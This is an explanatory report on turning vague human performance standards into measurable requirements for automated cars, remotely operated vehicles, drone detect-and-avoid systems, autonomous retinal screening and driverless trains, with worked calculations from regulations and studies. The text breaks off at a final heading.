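Having too few remote assistants can turn a short delay into a long one. If each car in a fleet of 300 asks for confirmation about once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests create 75 minutes of work per hour, which two assistants can handle. But if something happens across the whole city and every car asks at once, the same two assistants would need 75 minutes to answer them all. Answering all 300 within a minute would require 150 assistants.

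Staffing remote operators for the average hour is inadequate when a single event can affect many cars. A company could keep reserve staff, withdraw cars before a forecast storm, or let the cars handle more of the easy questions without an operator. The last option removes the queue for those questions, but it also removes a check that was presumably added for a reason.

### When the connection fails

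Remote operation seems most useful where the automation can't drive by itself. For example, a car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain can call an operator, who guides it through before it continues alone. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if the connection fails while the operator is guiding the car. The automated driving system would then have to bring the car to safety in conditions it wasn't designed for.

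A backup connection reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because the connection still depends on mobile-phone masts and network traffic that the manufacturer doesn't control. Some companies and researchers choose roads with reliable coverage or slow the car when the signal weakens. Others have proposed keeping a clear corridor ahead of the car so it can brake if the signal disappears.

Braking in a straight line may not be safe either, because it doesn't account for what is behind the car. In an earlier study, Brettin and other researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street with another car following it. They tried different braking rates and reaction times, and judged that, under their assumptions, simply braking could be unsafe. A Level 2 assistance system can't take over from the remote operator, because it is designed to have a human supervisor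 and the operator can't supervise it without a connection.

Brettin and colleagues therefore start from the car's ability to stop safely without the connection. Let R be the conditions in which the operator can drive or assist the car remotely, and S the conditions in which the car can reach an acceptable minimal risk condition by itself. Their rule amounts to

teleoperation domain = R ∩ S,

where ∩ means that both must hold. If an operator can guide the car through snow but the car can't stop safely in snow unaided, snow is outside the domain, even with a perfect signal.

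One example is a car on a motorway at up to 80 km/h. Its automated driving system can handle sunshine but not rain, while an operator can drive in both. A separate stopping system works in rain, so the operator may take over when rain begins. Neither the automated system nor the stopping system can handle snow, so a regulator might approve the car for summer but not for winter.

Under this approach, if losing the connection leads to a safe stop, the stopping system would need the more demanding safety rating, while the connection might need only ordinary quality management. Brettin and colleagues want the car to reach safety without relying on the remote operator, whereas the operational envelope for ships allows a person's response to be part of the plan for keeping the ship safe.

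The car still has to recognise the boundary of S. If rain turns to snow while the operator is driving, she may not notice until the connection fails that the stopping system no longer works. Her presence could make this more likely, because she can keep driving in conditions that would have stopped the automation.

Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a system that can stop safely with no person to fall back on is effectively a Level 4 system, even if stopping is all it can do. This is a more basic limitation, because companies often propose remote operation to avoid the difficulty of building Level 4 vehicles, and this rule brings some of that difficulty back. Stopping safely among roadworks should be easier than driving through them, but the car must still detect the workers, the barriers and the traffic behind it. The researchers also have not built or tested the stopping system. One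 of them works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars, although the rule restricts that business as well as supporting it.

They allow that a company might knowingly leave the domain in an emergency, for example to rescue people from a natural disaster. In ordinary service, the stopping system gives the remote operator time to do her job. German rules require her to assess the situation after an autonomous vehicle stops this way. If the car is safely out of traffic, she can take a minute to check its surroundings before deciding whether it should move.

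## Using a competent human driver as the performance standard

A car that spends nearly all its time driving must do more than stop safely. United Nations Regulation 157 has specific rules for some dangers, such as another car cutting in. For other conditions, it requires the system to minimise risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. China's standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars makes a similar comparison.

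### Why regulators compare the car with a person

Comparing an autonomous car with a competent human driver covers situations that regulators haven't listed. If a mattress slides off a roof rack, an examiner can ask what a good driver would have done, even if no rule covers that case. Like any standard that specifies results, the comparison applies whatever technology the car uses. It also sets a plausible minimum. Cars that drive worse than careful people would make the roads more dangerous, while a rule that cars must never crash would keep out some that drive much better than people do.

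The drawback of this standard is that it doesn't define a measurable level of performance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told NHTSA that it was concerned about this requirement in the new global rules and wanted requirements that regulators can assess and verify. The complaint is fair, even though carmakers have an interest in knowing what they have to pass, because people who agree on the phrase "competent human driver" can mean quite different things by it.

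### Which driver, and in which situations

Crash statistics cover all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Suppose these drivers account for a tenth of the distance driven and crash ten times as often per kilometre as everyone else. If careful drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

A system with 40 percent fewer crashes than average then has a rate of 1.14, which is much better than the average driver's and slightly worse than the careful driver's. The word "careful" rules out the average driver as the standard, but it doesn't specify how skilled the driver should be. The standard could be an attentive commuter or a police driver with advanced training.

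Regulation 157 also makes the comparison in two ways. Its rule for unlisted conditions is based on how well a driver could handle the situation, while its definition of "unreasonable risk" is based on overall risk compared with that of a competently and carefully driven car. Suppose careful drivers would have 100 crashes over some distance, and automated cars avoid 90 of these but have 20 others that a careful driver would have avoided. The automated cars have only 30 crashes, so they easily pass the overall comparison, but they fail the situational one 20 times. A person hurt in one of those 20 crashes could reasonably complain that the car drove worse than she would have.

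Another rule in the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another one, even if a human driver could not. The European Commission likewise requires that automated vehicles cause no foreseeable and preventable accidents, without specifying whether a human or a machine must be able to prevent them. A machine with fast reactions and sensors facing every direction can prevent some crashes that no person could.

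If Regulation 157 had applied to the car in the Cruise collision, the car might have passed the comparison with a human driver for the first impact but failed the requirement to avoid any collision it safely can.

### Collision rules with numbers

For some dangers, Regulation 157 sets figures or exact conditions instead of referring to a driver. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it may operate. It must also avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and shortened the gap. At up to 60 km/h, it must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it only needs strategies to make such a collision less likely.

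The rule for a car that cuts in uses the time to collision, TTC, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The system measures up to the rule if it avoids every crash in which

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of v² / (2 × 6) to lose a closing speed of v, and dividing this distance by v gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds presumably allow for the system to react and for the brakes to take effect.

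At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule requires the system to avoid the crash if the other car is 12 metres ahead when its wheel reaches that point, but not if it is 11 metres ahead. The rule also assumes that the other car keeps a steady speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

### Two model drivers

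Few situations fit such a short formula, so Regulation 157 also offers two reference driver models as guidance. Engineers simulate a dangerous situation with one of the models controlling the car. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too. The models cover three dangerous motorway situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead swerves away to reveal a slower or stationary one, or a car ahead brakes suddenly.

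In one model, the driver treats another car as harmless while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane. Once the car strays further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver then brakes if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, reaching the full deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. The total delay of 1.15 seconds before braking is near the fast end of the 1.1 to 1.6 seconds that Exponent gave for a reasonable human driver.

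The delay is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with its side 0.8 metres from the marking. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it is 15 centimetres over the marking when the model begins to brake. If it swerves across at 2 m/s, it is almost 1.9 metres over, more than halfway across the model's lane.

At a sideways speed of 1 m/s and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the model driver needs a gap of about 13.7 metres at the point where the cut-in rule applies. The rule allows the system only 11.8 metres, so in this case the system must perform slightly better than the model driver.

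The European Commission's Joint Research Centre objected to models of this kind in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), because the regulation's original models either did nothing or braked fully. A careful driver who sees a car edging towards her lane may slow gently, long before there is an emergency. The Centre's Fuzzy Safety Model imitates this by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a gap can be somewhat unsafe and call for some braking. The United Nations has since added the model to the regulation.

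The fuzzy model first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the model's path in time to cause a collision. It then compares the gap with two distances:

safe gap = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 4) − u² / (2 × 7) + 2

unsafe gap = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 6) − u² / (2 × 7)

The model's car travels at speed v and the other car at speed u. The model takes 0.75 seconds to respond, can brake comfortably at 4 m/s² or urgently at 6 m/s², and assumes that the other car may brake at 7 m/s². The extra 2 metres are the intended gap between the cars once both have stopped.

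If the model is driving at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, the safe gap is 108 metres and the unsafe gap is 69 metres. A gap of 90 metres is roughly halfway between the two, so the model brakes at about 2 m/s², half its comfortable maximum. If the gap falls below 20 metres with the speeds unchanged, a separate emergency calculation raises the braking from 4 towards 6 m/s².

Mattas and colleagues compared four models using real traffic data and judged the fuzzy model the most suitable. They had designed it themselves, so a test by other researchers is valuable.

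### Thirty-eight near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. The sample excluded distracted drivers, who would not count as careful, and drivers who steered away, because the models can only brake.

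The researchers reconstructed how both cars had moved. They removed the driver's braking from the simulation, kept her car at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when it braked. They also ran all 38 events with no reaction, and 24 ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Full-braking model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the driver | | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
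| Events in which it braked later than the driver | | 27 | 10 |
| Other car still entirely in its own lane when braking began | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The full-braking model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, as expected from the 2 m/s example. Research on rear-end crashes has shown that people respond faster in more urgent situations, and Olleja and colleagues think the same probably applies to cut-ins. Most of the drivers also started braking before the other car crossed the marking.

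The fuzzy model had the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the driver did, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Its sideways check explains much of this. In the example with a 90-metre gap, the car needs about ten seconds to catch up with and pass the other car. A drift of 20 centimetres a second would close a sideways gap of 1.6 metres in eight seconds, so the model predicts a collision and brakes. A driver who wanders slightly within her lane could easily drift that fast for a moment.

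A system approved under the full-braking model could still crash where ordinary attentive drivers don't. The fuzzy model could make the standard too strict. Suppose a car wobbles in its lane, then swerves into the next lane two seconds later. The model may avoid the crash only because it had already braked for the wobble, which a careful driver would have ignored. The crash would then count as preventable even though that driver couldn't have prevented it. An automated car that braked as readily as the fuzzy model could also annoy its passengers and surprise the driver behind.

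The three crashes are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the sample contained only near-crashes, which guaranteed the human drivers a perfect record. The differences in timing are more convincing, since both were statistically significant. The sample came from 685 events, only three of which were crashes, so leaving out crashes can't have removed many slow drivers. However, the original study looked for events partly by hard braking, so it could have missed drivers who hardly reacted and avoided a crash by luck.

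Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and a third were under 25, so they were probably less experienced than most drivers. A model of a competent and careful driver should perform at least as well as they did, but the full-braking model performed worse.

Engström and other Waymo researchers have developed a model that could account better for urgency. It represents a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict. According to Olleja and colleagues, she expects other road users to behave in certain ways and responds when they don't. A sudden swerve should contradict her expectations sooner than a slow drift, so her response time can vary with the situation.

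This driver is more attentive than any real person can be for a whole journey, and so sets a stricter standard than the average driver, but still reacts as a human would. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering the approach for future models but did not test it on their 38 events. As with the fuzzy model, independent tests would be especially useful, because Waymo built the model and also builds cars that it could be used to assess.

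### Specifying behaviour instead of a driver

A behaviour-based specification sets rules for what the car must do, without simulating a person. One example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published in 2017 by engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Its rule for following another car is based on a bad case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and the car behind speeds up for a moment before it responds.

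Let v be the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car ahead. During its response time t, the car behind accelerates at a, so it travels

vt + ½at²

and reaches a speed of v + at. It then brakes at b and needs another

(v + at)² / 2b

to stop. The car ahead, braking at B, stops after u² / 2B. The cars don't touch if the gap at the start is at least

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

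or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car behind responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4, while the car ahead brakes at 8. The required gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

With a response time of 1 second it is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Other choices change the result even more:

| Response time | Braking, car behind | Braking, car ahead | Required gap |
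|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

The rule gives the car behind a duty that an examiner can check from recorded speeds and distances. If someone cuts in and shortens the gap, the car behind must brake, but the driver who cut in is responsible for the danger. This divides responsibility more clearly than the phrase "competent and careful" does.

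The rule guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. If good tyres let the car ahead brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8, a gap of 40.4 metres is 2.8 metres too short. On ice, the car behind may be unable to brake at 4 m/s². Engineers could choose figures cautious enough for nearly every case, but the longer gaps would reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are 4.5 metres long and travel at 20 m/s, a lane can carry about 1,600 an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres and about 1,200 with gaps of 56.5 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into long gaps.

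The RSS formula can't determine how much traffic flow is worth giving up for safety, or how hard to assume the car ahead will brake. It can be stricter or looser than Regulation 157, depending on the figures used. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires a gap of at least 26.7 metres. With the other figures as in the first row of the table, RSS requires 30.2 metres if the car behind brakes at 4 m/s² and 17.2 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s².

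People choosing these figures will probably look at how careful drivers behave, which reintroduces the human standard. The fuzzy model also uses almost the same formula for the safe gap as RSS, but leaves out the acceleration and adds 2 metres. For two cars at 20 m/s, this gives a gap of 38.4 metres, close to the 40.4 metres in the example.

The models differ more in what happens when the gap is too short. Mattas and colleagues criticise RSS, like the regulation's original models, for assuming that a driver either doesn't react or brakes fully. A driver who eases off the accelerator early may never let the gap get short enough for RSS to require a response.

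### Leaving the choice to manufacturers

UN Regulation 185 and its global counterpart keep the comparison with a competent and careful driver, and officials have been drafting guidance on how to apply it. Proposed wording in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the talks on vehicle regulations, describes the driver as a general concept that doesn't depend on any technology. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, and how they account for national differences. They could use a reference driver, a behaviour-based specification or both, and the guidance would not presume that any one approach is better.

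The proposal asks for care with data on real drivers, including which drivers the data cover and how manufacturers interpret the data. For example, a database that includes drunk drivers would make the standard easier to meet. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal from May 2026, also accepts both approaches and asks manufacturers to explain their choice.

The guidance was still a draft in September 2026. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a working party then sent it on for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop for experts to compare their interpretations of the new rules first met on October 15.

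Flexibility is sensible while the available models have such clear faults, since requiring either one would make its errors part of the standard. But it also lets a manufacturer choose the comparison that suits its car. For example, a crash after a fast swerve might count as unpreventable under the full-braking model but preventable under the fuzzy one, and an examiner who saw only the full-braking result would have no reason to object. Asking for results under more than one approach would make this harder to hide, without anyone having to decide which is best.

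National differences in driving also make this standard difficult to apply. If drivers in one country usually leave short gaps, an automated car that does the same will fit in with the traffic and attract fewer cut-ins, but it will have less room to stop. The manufacturer has to decide whether the local habit counts as competent driving there or is just a common fault.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without those vehicles. The second aim concerns the total effect on the roads, so cars that meet the first could still fall short of it, for example by replacing safe train journeys with car trips.

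The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) considered the original 60 km/h version of Regulation 157. One criterion was that a system should avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid. The evidence would come from safety documents, track tests and a drive on real roads. The government reasoned that the cars would brake for an impending collision ahead or try to avoid it by manoeuvring within the lane. A careful driver would do that too, but the government didn't state how soon the driver would start braking or whether the car would start later.

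## Turning professional duties into measurable requirements in aviation, medicine and rail

"Competent and careful" is one of many phrases that describe a professional duty without measuring it. Pilots must stay "well clear" of other aircraft, eye doctors must notice a diseased retina, and train drivers must watch the track. These instructions work because a trained person supplies the details. To convert one into a threshold for a machine, someone has to decide:

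1. which harm the duty exists to prevent;
2. which measurable quantity shows that the harm is near or already present;
3. where the limit lies, based on an acceptable risk or on how well people perform;
4. which people, equipment and conditions the limit applies to;
5. what the machine does when it can't make the measurement.

### Staying "well clear"

A pilot on board stays clear of other aircraft by looking out of the window for them and deciding what separation is safe. Rorie, Monk and colleagues call this a subjective judgment in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, and two good pilots could choose different distances. A remote pilot can't look out of the window, so her aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system, which senses nearby traffic and helps her steer away from it. The engineers who build the system need to know what distance counts as too close.

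Edwards (2011) proposed treating "well clear" as a separation standard, with its boundary at the point where the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable. In 2015 a US research panel defined such a boundary for large unmanned aircraft, according to Lincoln Laboratory's *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019). The panel started from a required probability of a near mid-air collision once an aircraft has crossed the boundary. A near mid-air collision is a pass so close that whether the aircraft hit each other is largely a matter of luck.

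As an invented example, suppose a simulation runs 10,000 encounters in which neither aircraft reacts, and 20 end in a near mid-air collision. If the aircraft cross a small boundary in 400 encounters, including those 20, the risk of a near mid-air collision after crossing it is 20/400, or 5 percent. If they cross a larger boundary in 1,000 encounters, again including those 20, the risk is 20/1,000, or 2 percent. A panel that accepts a risk of at most 2 percent would reject the small boundary.

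A larger boundary nearly always looks safer by this measure, but it also makes aircraft turn aside for traffic that was never going to come close, so the researchers needed other criteria. Inside GNSS reports that an early choice combined 35 seconds, 4,000 feet horizontally and 700 feet vertically, because it led to the fewest resolution advisories, the urgent instructions to pilots to avoid a collision. Another candidate used 30 seconds, 6,000 feet and 475 feet.

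The vertical limit later fell to 450 feet. Pilots flying by sight often cruise 500 feet above or below traffic on instrument flight plans, so a 700-foot limit would have counted many ordinary passes as violations. That was probably one reason for the change. The first edition of the US standard, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2017), came from a body that writes technical standards for aviation. Under the definition from that phase of the work, two aircraft are no longer well clear when all three of these conditions hold:

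- the modified time to closest approach, τ, is 35 seconds or less;
- on their present courses, they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally;
- their altitudes differ by 450 feet or less.

If the aircraft are r feet apart horizontally and closing at c feet per second, then

τ = (r² − 4,000²) / (r × c),

and τ counts as zero once r is 4,000 feet or less. The simpler formula r / c would fail when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At 1,000 feet apart and a closing speed of 20 feet per second, it gives 50 seconds, so the two would still count as well clear.

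Suppose an unmanned aircraft and a light aeroplane fly straight at each other, each at 250 feet per second (148 knots), with 300 feet between their altitudes. The two distance conditions already hold, so whether they are well clear depends only on the time, τ. At 20,000 feet apart, τ is 384,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 38.4 seconds, and they are well clear. At 18,000 feet, τ is 34.2 seconds, and they are no longer well clear. The change happens when they are about 18,400 feet (three nautical miles) apart, about 37 seconds before they pass. If their altitudes differed by 500 feet, they would stay well clear even as one passed directly over the other.

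The definition also determines how far away the sensors must detect other aircraft. Warning the remote pilot 25 seconds before the boundary adds 12,500 feet to the detection range, bringing it to about 30,900 feet. Some unmanned aircraft are too small to carry the radar that the first standard assumed. In *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, Chen, Gill and colleagues therefore compared four other definitions for encounters with aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The four offered comparable safety, and the researchers preferred one without a time condition, a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 feet that extends 450 feet above and below the unmanned aircraft.

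In the head-on example, the aeroplane would enter this cylinder only 4.4 seconds before the two met. The warning still has to come much earlier, but a sensor range of 14,700 feet would now provide the same 25 seconds. The two definitions are presumably about equally safe across the mix of traffic in the simulations, but not necessarily equally cautious in a fast head-on encounter. For small drones, the working definition in AOPA's *Safe separation defined* is 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. The numerical meaning of "well clear" therefore depends on the aircraft and what it can sense.

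According to RTCA, some committee members who worked on the standard worried about how usable the definition was and how safe the system would be compared with a pilot who looks out of the window. They also lacked a formal safety analysis and a top-level performance requirement from which to derive the detailed ones. Such a requirement could use the risk ratio, which is the probability of a collision when the system is used divided by the probability when it isn't. If the system reduced the 20 near mid-air collisions in the invented simulation to 2, its risk ratio for those events would be 0.1.

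Pilots also have a duty to avoid a collision when separation has failed, which may take a much sharper manoeuvre. A representative of the Airline Pilots Association, quoted in Inside GNSS, complained that the work seemed to be "just focusing on self separation". RTCA records the same worry about equipment that shows the remote pilot how to "regain well clear" but has no explicit collision-avoidance function. The US aviation authority, the FAA, commissioned a safety panel to examine these concerns.

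### Diagnosing eye disease without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose their sight each year. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR was designed to detect the disease in a family doctor's office. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software determines whether the patient needs a specialist, without any clinician reading the images. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore.

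In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested an AI system for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy in 900 people at ten primary-care sites. They first defined what the system had to detect as "more than mild" retinopathy, meaning level 35 or higher on an established severity scale, or swelling in the central retina, in at least one eye. This threshold follows clinical guidelines, under which people below it return in a year and people at or above it need an evaluation for treatment.

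Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded a separate set of photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. The researchers then compared the software's decisions with these grades. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. The plan set two values for each measure in advance:

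| | Value to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its targets of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above its target, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85 percent, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat lower than the target. The statistical test was designed to show that sensitivity was above 75 percent, and the result was well above that threshold.

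IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, and at least one author was affiliated with the company. However, an outside contractor locked the software and denied IDx access to the system and its results until the data were final. Fixing the limits beforehand also stopped anyone from choosing them to suit the results. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, had advised on the trial's design, and in 2018 it authorised IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

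The targets were well above some measurements of doctors' performance. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly detected 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases, depending on the study, by the same severity standard. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison isn't direct. Still, a regulator who required only the performance of a typical doctor could have set a very low threshold.

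### Which patients, and which photographs

The authorisation covers people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and those who had had retinal surgery or laser treatment. A doctor can change her approach for such patients, whereas the software would apply the same test to everyone.

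The reliability of a result also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. About 24 percent of the people in the trial's main analysis had the disease. Among 1,000 such people, the system would miss about 31 of the 240 with the disease and correctly clear 689 of the 760 without it, so about 4 percent of its "not detected" results would be wrong. If half the patients had the disease and the system's accuracy stayed the same, about 12 percent of those results would be wrong.

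Unreadable photographs need a separate rule. In the trial, the operator had three attempts to take photographs the software would accept. If it still rejected them, she gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried up to three more times. Nearly a quarter of participants needed the drops. 33 people still had no usable result, and 10 of them had the disease.

If the system had treated those 33 people as healthy, it would have detected 173 of the 208 cases, or 83 percent. If it had referred all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 cases, or 88 percent, would have reached one, along with 23 people without the disease. Referring them seems much the better rule, since cataracts made photographs harder to take and people with cataracts need an eye doctor anyway. Somebody has to choose the rule before the system is used, because the software can't examine the eye from another angle or notice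 that a patient looks worried.

The operators also matter, since they had never photographed eyes before and received only four hours of training. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, and Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower figure in the trial partly to image quality and partly to the stricter comparison. Meeting a threshold in the laboratory would therefore have been little evidence of how the software would perform in a family doctor's office. When the manufacturer paired the software with a handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, it registered a new study at eight sites, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

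Other manufacturers have followed the same approach. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the AEYE-DS system in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients. The system looks for the same grade of disease, again in people without an earlier diagnosis, and is again compared with expert readers. The manufacturer employs many of the researchers, so an independent study would be valuable.

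*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, and notes that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the diagnoses. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent. It also cites a study of 30,405 screening episodes in England in which another system, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 95.7 percent. Sensitivity depends on the patients and on how strictly the experts grade them, so this figure doesn't show that EyeArt is better than IDx-DR.

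The number of clinics and the completion rate are evidence of access, which was the reason for automating the diagnosis, but not of accuracy in everyday use. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes her continual feedback. If the software misses a case, the patient goes home with a reassuring result, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the next examination.

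### How far a train driver can see

Barriers keep people and cars off the tracks of driverless metros. On ordinary railways, fencing every line would cost too much, so a driverless train has to detect obstacles itself. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) found no widely accepted measure that connected the railway's safety requirements with the work of AI developers.

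Railway law has mostly set requirements for the driver rather than for the driving task. According to *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* (Milius, Cogan and colleagues, 2025), a German report on requirements for automatic trains, a licensed driver needs full distance vision (1.0), with at least 0.5 in the weaker eye, and her hearing loss may not exceed 40 decibels at certain pitches. The licence rules do not specify how far away she must notice someone on the track.

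European rules allow the safety of a new railway system to be proven by comparison with an existing one. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that the existing system can be a human driver, much as regulators compare automated cars with a careful motorist. This comparison requires measuring the driver's performance, and the driver and the new system must have similar functions, inputs and conditions. Experts generally accept that a colour camera is similar enough to an eye, but a system with other sensors may need a further argument.

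Tagiew and Balaji collected earlier measurements of how far away drivers notice obstacles. In daytime field experiments in Germany, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres, a person in a safety jacket at 400 metres and a car at 300 metres. At night, all three distances fell below 60 metres. In Japanese accident records, the median distance at which drivers detected a fallen rock was 30 metres.

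Trains need much more room than that to stop. At 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² travels

44.4² / (2 × 1) = 986 metres

before it stops. To stop within 240 metres, it would have to be going no faster than about 79 km/h, even if the driver reacted instantly. The horn can still help at higher speeds. A person who needs five seconds to get off the track needs a warning when the train is 222 metres away, so a driver who notices her at 240 metres is just in time. "Watch the track" therefore contains at least two functions, warning people and stopping the train, and they need very different detection distances.

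Accident data suggest that a driver's lookout seldom prevents a collision. Tagiew and Balaji cite a study of one undisclosed European region in which drivers could avoid about 28 percent of collisions in good visibility and 12 percent in all conditions. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16 to 40 percent. If the figures are roughly right, a machine could match human drivers and still fail to avoid most collisions.

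### The orange cubes

Milius and colleagues measured drivers' reactions under more controlled conditions, in simulators at the Technical University of Berlin and the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The public dataset contains 711 reactions from 43 qualified drivers. Bright orange or duller brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared beside or on the track about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one.

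Drivers noticed larger cubes, brighter cubes and cubes at higher speeds sooner. For the small, dull cube, the average reaction times translate into these distances:

| Speed | Time until the horn | Distance covered | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 13.7 s | 152 m | 648 m |
| 100 km/h | 5.9 s | 163 m | 637 m |
| 160 km/h | 3.2 s | 140 m | 660 m |

The drivers noticed the cube at almost the same distance at 160 km/h as at 40, which makes them appear four times as quick at the higher speed. Presumably the cube was too small to see until they were about 650 metres away. The fastest runs also used a different route and train-protection system, so speed wasn't the only difference. A requirement in metres would avoid the mistake of applying the 13.7 seconds at all speeds, which would let a train at 160 km/h come within about 190 metres of the cube before the system had to react.

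These averages probably overstate the drivers' performance, because the drivers had been told to look for cubes, which appeared far more often than real obstacles do. Tagiew and Balaji also point out that neither the report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that drivers missed. A driver who notices nine cubes at 650 metres and misses the tenth would still have an average detection distance of 650 metres.

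The simulators also displayed objects at different sizes. At 800 metres, a 90-centimetre cube should span about 3.9 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The Berlin simulator showed it at 3.8 arcminutes, but the DLR simulator showed it at 6.7, and drivers there reacted faster. A requirement based only on the DLR figures could exceed what human eyes can do on a real track.

Milius and colleagues turned their results into a tool that predicts reaction times for other speeds and object sizes. They recommend it mainly for demonstrations and advise against using it as a general basis for technical requirements. DIN (2025), the German standards institute, has published a specification that contains methods for measuring drivers' performance and examples of results, including reaction time, distance to the obstacle and the share of accidents avoided. None of this work sets a distance that a driverless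 train must achieve. A project on test scenarios runs until April 2027, but DLR's *ATO application scenarios* states that it can't deliver final, executable test cases.

### What each number kept and lost

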